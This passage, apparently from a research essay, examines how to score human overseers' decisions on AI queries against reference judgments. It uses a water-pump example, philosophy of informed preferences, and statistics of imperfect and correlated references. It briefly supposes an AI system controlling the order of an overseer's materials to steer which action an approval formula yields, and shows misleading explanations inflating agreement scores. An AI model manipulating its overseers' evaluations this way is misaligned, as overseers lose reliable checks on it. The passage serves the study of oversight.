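A better arrangement is to ask each side only for what it knows. The experts estimate how likely each outcome is under each action, the overseer says how bad each outcome would be, and researchers calculate the decision. Lau and Redlawsk's formula for a correct vote divides the work in a similar way. If p_k(a) is the experts' probability of outcome k after action a, and w_k is the overseer's loss from that outcome, the reference judgment is the action with the smallest expected loss:

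$$r = \arg\min_a \sum_k p_k(a)\,w_k.$$

For the pump, let C be the loss from closing, L the loss from a failure and q the chance of failure if the manager waits. Waiting has an expected loss of qL, so closing is better when qL > C, or

$$q > \frac{C}{L}.$$

With C = 10, the manager's threshold is one third (10/30) and the engineers' is one fifth (10/50). Researchers' choice of whose losses to use matters only between these two values.

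That interval covers about 13% of the range from 0 to 1. If the chance of failure were spread evenly over that range, a panel of perfectly informed engineers would give the manager's answer in about 87% of queries. The share could be higher in practice because most pumps are safe, or lower if the AI system asks mainly about close calls. Disagreements inside the interval also do the manager relatively little harm. By the manager's own values, closing instead of waiting loses an extra 10 − 30q, which is 4 when q is one fifth and falls to zero when q is one third.

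The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, so the manager can say how many times worse a failure would be than closing the pump, without putting an absolute number on the failure. A rough answer is often enough. If the manager says "two to four times worse", the threshold lies between one quarter and one half. The reference is then to wait if the estimated chance of failure is 0.1 and to close the pump if it is 0.7. At 0.3 the reference is undetermined, and researchers should record it that way.

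The division between facts and values is less clean than the formula suggests. Suppose that a failure can mean either a short outage, which everyone counts as a loss of 10, or a burst main, which everyone counts as 130. If the manager believes that one failure in six bursts the main, the average loss is

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 130 = 30.$$

If the engineers believe that one in three does, their average is 50. The apparent difference in values would then be a factual disagreement about pipes, and using the manager's 30 would put an error into the reference. The remedy is to divide the outcomes more finely, until the overseer is weighing things he or she understands, such as six hours without water in one district. Someone still has to list the outcomes, and an expert may omit one that only the manager would have thought of.

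### What the calculation leaves out

Many overseers will struggle to state their weights. Researchers can infer them from a series of choices, as in *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, where 152 patients chose between treatments with different risks. Their choices implied that a disabling stroke mattered 2.6 times as much as major bleeding outside the skull and 16 times as much as less serious bleeding. Physicians' choices implied different weights. Both sets of weights are group averages, and researchers would need many choices from one manager to estimate his or her weights with any precision.

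An AI model could also infer the weights from the overseer's past writing and decisions. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends a similar idea for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that people can directly read any evidence of the patient's wishes in their records, and that without such evidence the model will produce a plausible guess based on other people. The objection is weaker for a manager with thousands of past decisions, because nobody has time to read them. But if the model's guess sounded like the manager, it would be just as hard to detect.

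Duties fit the formula poorly. A manager who promised the hospital an uninterrupted supply may not see breaking that promise as a loss to weigh against others. Researchers can treat a duty as a constraint and remove the forbidden action before calculating, if the manager mentions the duty and knows how strict it is. That can be hard to know, because many promises have exceptions that people recognise only when they meet one.

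The calculation also goes wrong if it omits an option. Suppose that the chance of failure is 0.4, so that waiting all night has an expected loss of 12 for the manager and closing now loses 10. A free inspection in an hour would show whether the pump is going to fail. There is a 0.05 chance that it fails before the inspection and a 0.35 chance that the inspection finds a fault, in which case the manager closes it. The expected loss from waiting for the inspection is

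$$0.05\times 30 + 0.35\times 10 = 5.$$

Keeping the choice open for an hour halves the loss. This is easy to calculate with the formula once the inspection is on the list, but an experienced manager might think of the inspection when nobody else does.

Researchers could measure how much these omissions matter by comparing the calculated decisions with the ones managers make when they decide again, fully informed. The queries would have to be ones that managers can fully understand after a day's reading, or the new decisions wouldn't be a trustworthy check. Engineers would estimate the probabilities, give their own verdicts and predict each manager's decision. Managers would state their weights and, separately, decide each case after full study. Half the managers should state their weights before deciding and half afterwards, because stating weights first may lead people to calculate instead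 of deciding as they normally would, and stating them later may lead people to choose weights that justify their decisions. Most of the cases should fall between the managers' thresholds and the engineers', where the methods give different answers.

If managers repeat their own decision on 85% of closely matched cases, and are equally consistent in all of them, even the best possible stand-in would match only about 92% of their decisions. When the calculation matches fewer than that, the managers' own estimates of the chance of failure can help explain why. A manager who accepts the engineers' estimate of 0.3 but still closes the pump probably has a reason that the weights don't include. One who puts the chance at 0.5 has either misread the records or knows something about the pump that the engineers don't, and researchers would have to ask which.

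## Whether full information would produce one decision

A manager who decides differently about two matched pumps may have been careless, or full information may not settle the question, leaving no single informed decision to find. Expert panels, informed re-decisions and hidden-fact tasks each produce one answer to score against, but none of them shows by itself that a fully informed overseer would always reach that answer. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about a more ambitious version of the assumption that full information leads to one decision, because several of them used informed choice to define what is good for a person.

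### A person's good as informed choice

Getting what you want can be bad for you, for instance if you want to drink a glass of bleach that you think is water. Richard Brandt's 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* therefore gave authority only to desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posted as crazy88 described a problem for simple theories of this kind. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person wouldn't want to look it up, because they would already know.

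Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. He defined something as good for you if a fully informed version of you, free of errors in reasoning, would want you to want it in your actual situation. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) examines this definition.

A fully informed manager has read the inspection record and has no reason to order an inspection. But if an explanation leaves the condition of the shaft unclear, ordering one may be the best decision for the actual manager, even though the request shows that the explanation left something out. That decision would count as wrong under an agreement score that allows only "close" and "wait".

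### Sobel's and Rosati's objections

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare the lives a person could lead, an adviser has to know what each would be like. Sobel holds that people can learn what some lives are like only by living them, and that living one life can bias a person's experience of another. For example, someone who has spent twenty years as a monk can't then find out how a trader's life feels to a person who has never thought about monasteries.

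If so, an adviser can't learn about the lives by living them one after another. The most plausible alternative is that the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel thinks this would fail too, because remembering a life with an outlook shaped by many other lives may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. An adviser who stayed sane might look down on ordinary existence so much that they concluded the actual person would be better off dead.

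Sobel's other objection, which doesn't depend on amnesia, is that people's outlooks change over time, so the informed versions of a person at twenty and at fifty may give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for weighing their views against each other, which informed choice doesn't provide.

Connie Rosati added two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) set out in a review. One is that the fully informed adviser may lack authority over the person being advised. For example, to understand how much a person's blunt criticism hurts their friends, the adviser must be able to empathize with those friends. A person who lacks this ability may not care what such an adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate dessert because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like one.

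Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. Choosing peach ice cream over liquorice doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness determines which sensibilities you will have. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain kind of person, and an adviser who could appreciate both might have no character of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

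There may also be many ways to become fully informed. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that nobody could know everything without large changes to their mind, and that different changes could produce different desires. Even learning the same facts in a different order might have this effect. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but would regard it as insight after reading it. The "informed" self's decision then depends on whether becoming informed includes reading the novel.

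### What the replies give up

Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest consulting many versions of a person, each informed by a different route, and letting them vote and trade like members of a parliament. No single mind then has to hold every perspective or undergo amnesia. But the result may depend on which versions are included, and no member has the experience to compare every life. A vote can also pass 51 to 49, so a verdict doesn't show that the members agree. Muehlhauser and crazy88 can accept this because they offer the parliament as a practical way to estimate what someone values, not as a definition of it.

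Sobel later defended giving weight to informed desires, in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), against critics who saw no good reason to do so. He argues that information gives people a more accurate idea of what their options would be like. He compares this to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best, by cleansing their palate between flavours and varying the order. Researchers could treat an overseer's materials the same way.

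The most recent defence is Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025). It separates "informed" preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgment, from "ideal" preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities. Fumagalli argues that Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms apply only to ideal preferences. Norlin made much the same point about Rosati thirty years earlier, and *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's argument, quotes a similar suggestion by the philosopher Mark Murphy.

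Informed preferences can still be incomplete and partly inconsistent. Fumagalli handles this with a rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under the rule, option A is unambiguously better than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. If the choice varies with something that shouldn't matter, the rule leaves the answer open, unless the person demonstrably misunderstood the options. Bernheim concedes that the rule may rank few options when people are very inconsistent. Fumagalli replies that people rarely are, and that narrowing the range of answers is often useful. This seems a reasonable defence of informed preferences, but it gives up the assumption that every question has one informed answer.

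### From a whole life to one pump

Sobel's argument is forceful largely because it concerns the comparison of whole lives. The manager doesn't need to live two lives to compare closing a pump with waiting. Someone who has never seen a flooded street may underestimate the harm, but a visit or a conversation with residents would help a good deal. A day with the records also won't make the manager wish the rest of humanity dead.

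Rosati's point about authority is weak after a day's study but stronger after longer training. Suppose the manager needs an engineering degree to understand the vibration records, and afterwards counts a failed pump as a loss of 50, as the engineers do, instead of 30. At a 0.3 chance of failure, the decision changes from waiting to closing. The degree may have corrected a mistake about how bad failures are or replaced the manager's values with the profession's, and we can't tell which from the new decision alone. The objection therefore matters most for overseers with a skill gap, whose informed decision is also the hardest to observe.

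The order in which people receive information can affect even small decisions. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) describe primacy, the extra influence of what people learn early, as one of the most widely observed effects in behavioural research. More thought may not remove it. *Early positive information impacts final evaluations* (Gonzàlez-Vallejo, Cheng and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in which people evaluated four objects. The order of the information changed the evaluations, but whether people then thought about the objects consciously or unconsciously made no difference.

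Expertise doesn't reliably help either. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of hypothetical moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In the same researchers' *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), a compulsory delay and encouragement to consider other versions of the case together did not reduce the effect. These studies varied the order of whole cases, some of them puzzles with no practical consequences, so they are only indirect evidence about a manager reading one file. Still, they suggest that unlimited time would not guarantee a stable decision.

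### Approval after long consideration

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a target much closer to a reference judgment than an ideal adviser is. In his essay on approval-directed agents, from 2014, the AI estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If R(a) is the rating that action a would receive, the AI chooses

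$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)].$$

The overseer judges one action at a time and remains recognisably the same person, so most of the objections about whole lives don't apply. The AI can also use the expected value to act when more than one considered rating is possible. Suppose the manager would rate closing the pump 7 out of 10 whichever document came first in the file, but would rate waiting 9 if the maintenance log came first and 3 if the warning-light report did. If both orders are equally likely, waiting averages 6, so the AI closes the pump.

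But the average depends on how likely each order is. If the log came first more than two thirds of the time, waiting would average more than 7 and the AI would wait. The formula always yields an action, even though the manager has no single considered view of the pump. If the AI system could choose the order, it could control which action the formula yields, so researchers who use considered approval as a reference should fix or randomise the order of the materials without the system's involvement.

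### Disagreement that survives the evidence

Two people can each decide consistently and still disagree. Shemmer imagines a fully informed person who converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require. Someone else with the same facts could reasonably decline to convert, and more evidence wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) argues that AI safety research involves many judgments on which reasonable experts may disagree. For example, researchers sometimes study a model that they have trained to have a known flaw. Someone must then judge how much an experiment on that model reveals about whether a more advanced AI is covertly pursuing its own goals. Unlike a proof, this judgment has no clear criteria for success. One popular approach is to split hard questions into easier ones that people can check. Current methods assume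 that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly, but according to the paper, some parts are likely to remain contested. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

The paper supports this mainly with examples and doesn't measure how often experts disagree. Its historical example also shows that disagreement and error are different problems. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, so a panel of them would have agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer.

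Whether a small panel agrees is also weak evidence of how divided the wider profession is. Three experts chosen at random will disagree on a yes-or-no question 27% of the time even if 90% of experts would give the same answer, and they will be unanimous 25% of the time if experts are evenly divided. Researchers who want to know whether a question is contested need panels with more than the usual three members.

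### What to do with a split

Suppose ten managers from similar waterworks study the full files for ten queries, and the majority's decision on each becomes the reference. Two other managers decide the same queries quickly, one with the AI's explanations and one without.

| The AI asks to... | Informed managers who approve | Manager without explanations | Manager with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
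| Replace a worn filter | 10 of 10 | Approve | Approve |
| Restart a stalled fan | 10 of 10 | Approve | Approve |
| Postpone painting a fence | 10 of 10 | Approve | Approve |
| Test the backup generator | 10 of 10 | Refuse | Approve |
| Open a valve on a pipe under repair | 0 of 10 | Approve | Refuse |
| Send customers' bank details to a contractor | 0 of 10 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Run a pump with a hairline crack overnight | 6 of 10 | Refuse | Approve |
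| Cut the hospital's water pressure to spare an old main | 4 of 10 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lower the reservoir before a forecast storm | 6 of 10 | Approve | Refuse |
| Tell a district to boil its water after one doubtful test | 6 of 10 | Refuse | Refuse |

Over all ten queries, the manager with explanations matches the majority eight times and the other manager six times, so explanations raise the agreement score by 20 points, from 60% to 80%. If researchers drop the four contested queries, the gain grows to 33 points, from 67% to 100%. The manager with explanations now has a perfect score, although explanations made no difference on the dropped queries, where each manager matched the majority twice. QuALITY uses a milder rule that excludes only questions without a majority answer. It would keep all four contested queries, but it also leaves an easier set of questions.

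Now suppose that the AI stops asking and does what most informed managers would want. Across the hundred decisions that the ten managers made, it would go against a manager's informed decision 16 times. All 16 are in the four contested queries. For a system that can already predict the majority, these are the only queries where asking could change anything. (A system that might send out the bank details obviously needs to ask about more than these four.)

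Instead of dropping the contested queries, researchers can record the whole distribution of informed decisions. If p_i(d) is the share of informed managers who made decision d on query i, a manager who made the decisions d_i scores

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(d_i).$$

The scores happen to remain 80% and 60%, but the highest possible score is now 84%, because nobody can agree with everyone when informed people split 6–4. The manager with explanations is therefore 4 points short of the maximum, and disagreement among informed people accounts for most of the apparent 20-point shortfall.

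Overseers who decide with the majority still score higher on this measure. A manager whose own values support the minority decision gets only 0.4 for deciding correctly by those values. A group that decides just as informed managers do can also score lower than one that doesn't. If 60% of a group approve running the cracked pump and 40% refuse, the same split as among informed managers, their average score is 0.52, while a group that unanimously approved would score 0.60. Comparing the shares directly is a better way to evaluate explanations across many overseers, but to evaluate one overseer's decision, researchers need to know what that person would decide with full information.

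Researchers can also mark the four queries "no settled answer". This gives the same agreement score as dropping them, but it keeps them in the results, so researchers can still ask the overseer other questions about them, such as how many of the ten informed managers would agree with his or her decision. An overseer who says "about half" has learned something true about the boil-water notice, while one who says "all of them" may have read an explanation that hid the doubt. The label is probably the best default when informed people really do disagree, but researchers have to set a threshold for it in advance. Otherwise they could use it to excuse any query on which the explanation did badly. Even with the label, the manager must still decide whether to issue the notice.

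### Deciding again in a different order

A 6–4 split could come from ten managers with firm but different views, or from ten who would each change their mind if the pages of the file were in a different order. Researchers can find out which by repeating the informed re-decision with the materials reordered.

Randomly assigning each manager one order gives a partial answer. If 90% of managers wait when the maintenance log comes first, and 50% wait when the warning-light report comes first, then between 40% and 60% of managers would change their decision if the order changed. Even if the same share waited in both groups, the order could still affect individual managers, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

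Matched cases are more informative, because the same manager can decide about similar pumps from files arranged in the same order or in different orders. If managers repeat their decision 85% of the time when the order stays the same and 65% when it changes, the change in order probably accounts for the 20-point drop. In the 15% of cases where managers change their decision even though the order is the same, they may be close to indifferent, in which case little is at stake for them, or they may be tired. Asking how strongly they prefer each option would help tell which.

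A manager who reaches the same decision whatever order the information comes in has a settled answer, and researchers should use it as the reference for that manager even if most colleagues disagree. If the order changes the decision, researchers can show the manager both decisions and ask for a final one. Fumagalli cites experiments in which people willingly revised circular choices once they noticed them, so some managers will probably settle on one answer and be able to explain why. If a manager remains torn, researchers should record the reference as "no settled answer". An explanation that leaves that manager certain has misrepresented the evidence.

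## How errors in the reference change the measured result

Even when a query has one settled answer, researchers may record the wrong one, for example because a panel misread the file. The effect on the results depends on how often the reference is wrong and whether the overseer goes wrong on the same queries. If the overseer's errors are unrelated to those in the reference, a good explanation looks less helpful than it is, but if the two share errors, even a harmful explanation can look helpful.

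### Independent errors

Suppose that every query has two possible answers, approve or refuse. The overseer is right with probability a and the reference with probability r. Their errors are independent, so the overseer is no more likely to be wrong when the reference is wrong. The two match when both are right, which has probability ar, and when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to choose. The agreement score is therefore

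$$A = ar + (1-a)(1-r) = (1-r) + (2r-1)\,a.$$

Errors in the reference multiply a true gain by 2r − 1, where r is the reference's accuracy. Suppose r is 0.9 and an explanation raises the true accuracy, a, from 0.6 to 0.8. The measured score rises from 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 to 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, so a gain of 20 points is measured as 16. The same gain would be measured as 10 points if r were 0.75, and as zero if r were 0.5. The measured change is still in the right direction as long as the reference is right more often than not.

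Errors in the reference can distort the figures for one type of query much more. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, the overseer judges 80% of each type correctly, and the reference judges 90% of each type correctly. The reference then labels 180 requests as harmful, but only 90 of them are. The overseer refuses 72 of those 90 and 18 of the 90 mislabeled harmless requests, so it appears to catch only 50% of harmful requests instead of 80%. Its measured accuracy on harmless requests barely changes. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier with the same figures and got 79% instead of 80% for the common class. Deference queries are often this unbalanced, so researchers who report how many dangerous actions an overseer stopped need an especially accurate reference.

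### Shared errors

Now suppose that the reference is wrong in 10% of cases, the explanation repeats each of those errors, and the overseer follows it. In the other 90% of cases the overseer is right four times in five. The agreement score is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82,$$

but the overseer's true accuracy is only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The agreement score is even more misleading when these overseers are compared with unaided ones. Suppose that without the explanation overseers are right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the reference's. Their agreement score is then 74%, as calculated above. The explanation has lowered their accuracy by 8 points, to 72%, but raised their agreement score by 8 points, to 82%.

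In general, let c be the probability that the overseer and the reference are both wrong, minus the probability that independence would predict. Each shared error adds a match, and for given values of a and r it also leaves one more case in which both are right, so the score rises by 2c. The measured gain is

$$G_{\text{measured}} = (2r-1)\,G + 2\,(c_{\text{with}} - c_{\text{without}}).$$

If overseers share the reference's errors equally with and without the explanation, the last term is zero. It distorts the measured result when the explanation itself introduces the shared errors. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports the same pattern for medical tests. Its simulations compared two tests against one imperfect reference, and the difference in their accuracy was strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other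 did not.

Even a moderate correlation between a test's errors and the reference's can make the test look substantially more accurate than it is. In a numerical example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference misses half of all infections but never raises a false alarm. A new test that detects 80% of infections appears to detect 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's, but 96% if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people. Foody also simulated a classifier that was right 50% of the time, with a reference that was wrong 30% of the time, always on cases that the classifier also got wrong. The two would agree on 80% of cases.

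### How a panel comes to share the AI's errors

Engineers who learned from a misleading textbook will make the same mistakes as an AI model that learned from it, even if they never see the model's output. The link between the experts' errors and the model's is more direct when the experts consult the AI system while judging the case.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect of showing an AI's answers to the people who write the reference. Online workers tagged 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines by theme. Five workers read each excerpt, and the tags that at least three of them chose became the reference. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and superfluous tags, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the reference from workers who saw no suggestions, and 0.79 against the reference from workers who saw GPT-4's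 tags. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers endorsed also rose, from 8% to between 28% and 38%, so requiring unanimity would not have removed the effect. Some of the increase may reflect better tagging, because a suggestion can remind people of a theme they overlooked, but there were no correct answers to check this against. Specialists might also be less influenced by suggestions.

Adding an AI model from a different company to the panel has limited benefit, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT, Claude and Grok models on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each judge is wrong in 8% of cases, a second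 judge repeats about 60% of the first one's mistakes. The errors of these leading models had little correlation with those of smaller open-weight models (0.07 on average), but the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time.

A larger panel of AI judges doesn't solve the problem. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

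independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Part of that 9.1% is probably reasonable disagreement, since the reference was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that are often ambiguous. Most of the models are also a generation or more old, but the newer ones in the GPT, Claude and Grok comparison shared even more of their errors.

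### A simulation of panel size and evidence

Human panels have a similar limit when all the members see the same evidence. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) simulated patients with and without a disease, each of whom had taken four imperfect tests. Simulated experts estimated the probability of disease from the four results, and the panel counted the disease as present if their combined estimate passed a threshold. The study then used the panel's verdicts to score a new test that really detected 80% of cases. It ran 1,944 scenarios 1,000 times each, varying the size of the panel, the quality of the evidence and how much the experts differed.

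The mean squared error in the new test's detection rate was 0.007 with two, three or ten experts, which corresponds to an error of about 8 percentage points. Better evidence improved the estimated detection rate, which ranged across scenarios from 48.5% to 73.4% when the four tests were 70% accurate, and from 60.1% to 77.4% when they were 80% accurate. Adding an overconfident expert slightly lowered the average error but nearly doubled the error in the worst scenario.

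Adding experts can't supply a fact that none of them knows. But real engineers might know something the case file doesn't mention, and the simulated experts didn't, so the result is weaker evidence against large panels whose members have varied backgrounds.

The simulated panels usually made the new test look less accurate than it was, as the formula for independent errors predicts. The simulation generated the new test's errors independently of the errors in the panel's evidence. When an AI system has supplied both the explanation and the panel's file, their errors may not be independent, so researchers can't assume that the panel's errors will make their results conservative.

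The simulation may also overstate the errors of a panel that judges decisions. It compared verdicts with whether each patient had the disease, so even an ideal panel got some patients wrong because the evidence was inconclusive. A reference based on full information wouldn't count those verdicts as errors.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If researchers know r and the errors are independent, they can solve the formula for the overseer's true accuracy:

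$$a = \frac{A - (1-r)}{2r-1}.$$

A score of 0.74 with r = 0.9 gives 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, the correct value. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, lists seven corrections that rely on knowing the reference's accuracy.

When the overseer and the reference share errors, such a correction makes the result less accurate. The score of 0.82 becomes 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, although the overseer's true accuracy is 0.72. An explanation that lowered accuracy by 8 points then appears to have raised it by 10. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several corrections on simulated data, and all of them performed poorly when the test and the reference shared errors.

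### Estimating each expert's error rate

Researchers rarely know how accurate their expert raters are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. The procedure can start by treating the majority's answers as correct. It then calculates how often each rater disagrees with them, gives more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and recalculates the probability of each answer. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize.

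Suppose that it rates one engineer as right 95% of the time and two others as right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The first votes to close the pump and the others vote to wait. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of closing are

$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{(0.7/0.3)^2} = \frac{19}{5.4} \approx 3.5,$$

or a probability of about 78%. The better engineer outweighs the majority.

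Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. If the two weaker engineers always made the same mistakes, their agreement would provide no more evidence than one vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share training data and prompts. In that example, a method that assumes independence picks the wrong answer even when it uses each judge's exact error rate. Difficult cases can also make errors dependent, because they tend to mislead all the raters at once. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that Dawid and Skene's model has no term for case difficulty, while an alternative called GLAD does.

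Raters who make the same errors also look more accurate than they are, and shared errors are hard to detect. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence typically overestimated the detection rates of those two by about 9 percentage points. Standard checks for dependence identified the right pair only 10–12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the two independent tests 50–65% of the time. An overseer and a panel that had both relied on the same AI could easily pass as the two most accurate raters. More flexible models can allow for shared errors, but in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) describe the usual ones as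 difficult to implement.

Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method on the nine AI judges. It got 70.7% of the answers right on the main set of questions, slightly less than the 72.0% from a simple majority vote. On another set it did slightly better than the majority vote, but recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The method is useful when raters differ in skill and make mistakes independently, as specialists with separate training might.

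### Adjudicating a sample of cases

A more direct remedy is to establish the right answer much more carefully for some of the cases. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) tested a proposal by the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd to verify a subset of patients and then estimate accuracy from the verified and unverified patients together. In its study of tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, it concluded that such verification was necessary where infections were rare. For an overseer, the simplest version is to find the difference between the agreement score and true accuracy in the verified sample, then adjust the score for all cases by that amount. In the example of shared errors, the sample would show a score of about 82% and an accuracy of about 72%, so researchers would subtract about 10 points.

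The sample of cases to adjudicate has to be random, because adjudicating only the cases where the overseer and the reference disagree leaves every shared error in place. The overseer who scores 82% because of shared errors disagrees with the reference in 18% of cases. A perfect adjudicator would side with the reference in all of them, so the score would stay at 82%. With independent errors, adjudicating the disagreements would raise the score from 74% to 82%, slightly above the true 80%, because the 2% of cases in which both are wrong would still count as correct. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* also advises against adjudicating only the disagreements, which is known as discrepancy analysis.

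Adjudicators also need better evidence than the panel had, or at least different evidence. Three more engineers with the same file and the same AI assistant would probably confirm the panel's mistakes. An adjudicator who works from the original vibration recordings, without AI help, is more likely to find them.

### Using answers that experts can rule out

Sometimes no expert knows the right answer, but several can each say that a particular answer is wrong. A motor specialist may not know why a pump is shaking but may be certain that the motor isn't the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such statements.

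For a question with K possible answers, each answer has its own specialist. Researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is the right one. A "no" rules out one wrong answer, and every wrong answer has the same chance of being the one ruled out. An overseer who is right always avoids the ruled-out answer, while one who is wrong has chosen it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of cases in which the overseer avoids it, then

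$$q = a + (1-a)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

If there are four possible answers and an overseer avoids the ruled-out one in 90% of cases, the overseer's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Ruled-out answers carry less information than complete ones, so researchers need nearly four times as many in this example. The method also magnifies mistakes. If the specialists rule out the correct answer in 5% of cases, q falls to 0.87 and the estimate falls to 61%. The method adds nothing when the only choices are approving and refusing, because ruling out one is the same as choosing the other.

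Yin and colleagues tested the estimator with AI models on several sets of exam questions. With enough ruled-out answers to match the precision of the ordinary method, its estimates were within about 2 to 4 points of the accuracy measured with the full answer key. The researchers generated the ruled-out answers from the key instead of asking specialists, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't measure how often real specialists would be wrong. Specialists who all trusted the same textbook could rule out the same correct answers.

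### Errors typical of each kind of reference

| Reference | Typical source of error | Does the overseer tend to share it? | Likely effect on the measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Individual slips | No | Too small |
| Expert panel | The explaining AI, or the same textbooks or incomplete file | Yes, through the explanation | Too large |
| Informed re-decision | A misunderstanding that survives further study, or loyalty to the first answer | Yes | Too small or too large |
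| Hidden-fact task | An ambiguous question or a mistake in the key | Usually not | Too small |
| Hidden-fact task | An answer key that AI models helped to write | Possibly, through the explanation | Too large |

The informed re-decision is the most exposed to shared errors because the same person makes both decisions. An explanation can even change the reference. Suppose a tenth of managers misread a warning light, and no amount of study corrects them. Without an explanation, they make the same wrong decision twice, which counts as a match. If an explanation corrects them, they make the same right decision twice, which also counts as a match, so the measured result misses a true gain of 10 points. It also misses the harm when an explanation misleads managers who would otherwise have been right and further study doesn't undo the damage, because their two decisions still match.

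When a panel works without the AI and from an independently compiled file, its remaining mistakes are less likely to be related to the explanation, although shared training can still link them.

In a hidden-fact task, most errors in the answer key have little to do with the explanation, because the key is written first. If 3% of the answers are wrong, a true gain of 20 points will look like 18.8. But the errors do become related to the explanation if AI models write the key. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well AI systems judge responses, because some of its answers come from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude. A mistake that both models made would count as the correct answer, and an explanation from a similar model could lead an overseer to the same mistake.

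## Whether results from concealed facts hold when the overseer lacks skill

Hidden-fact tasks can have very reliable answer keys, but they usually give the overseer an easier problem than a more capable AI would. If experimenters hide an inspection record from the waterworks manager, they create an information gap, and the manager will know what to do once someone tells him or her that the shaft is cracked. A manager who has the vibration records but can't read them has a skill gap. An explanation can't give the manager an engineer's training, so he or she has to decide whether to believe an interpretation he or she can't check.

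### What concealment leaves out

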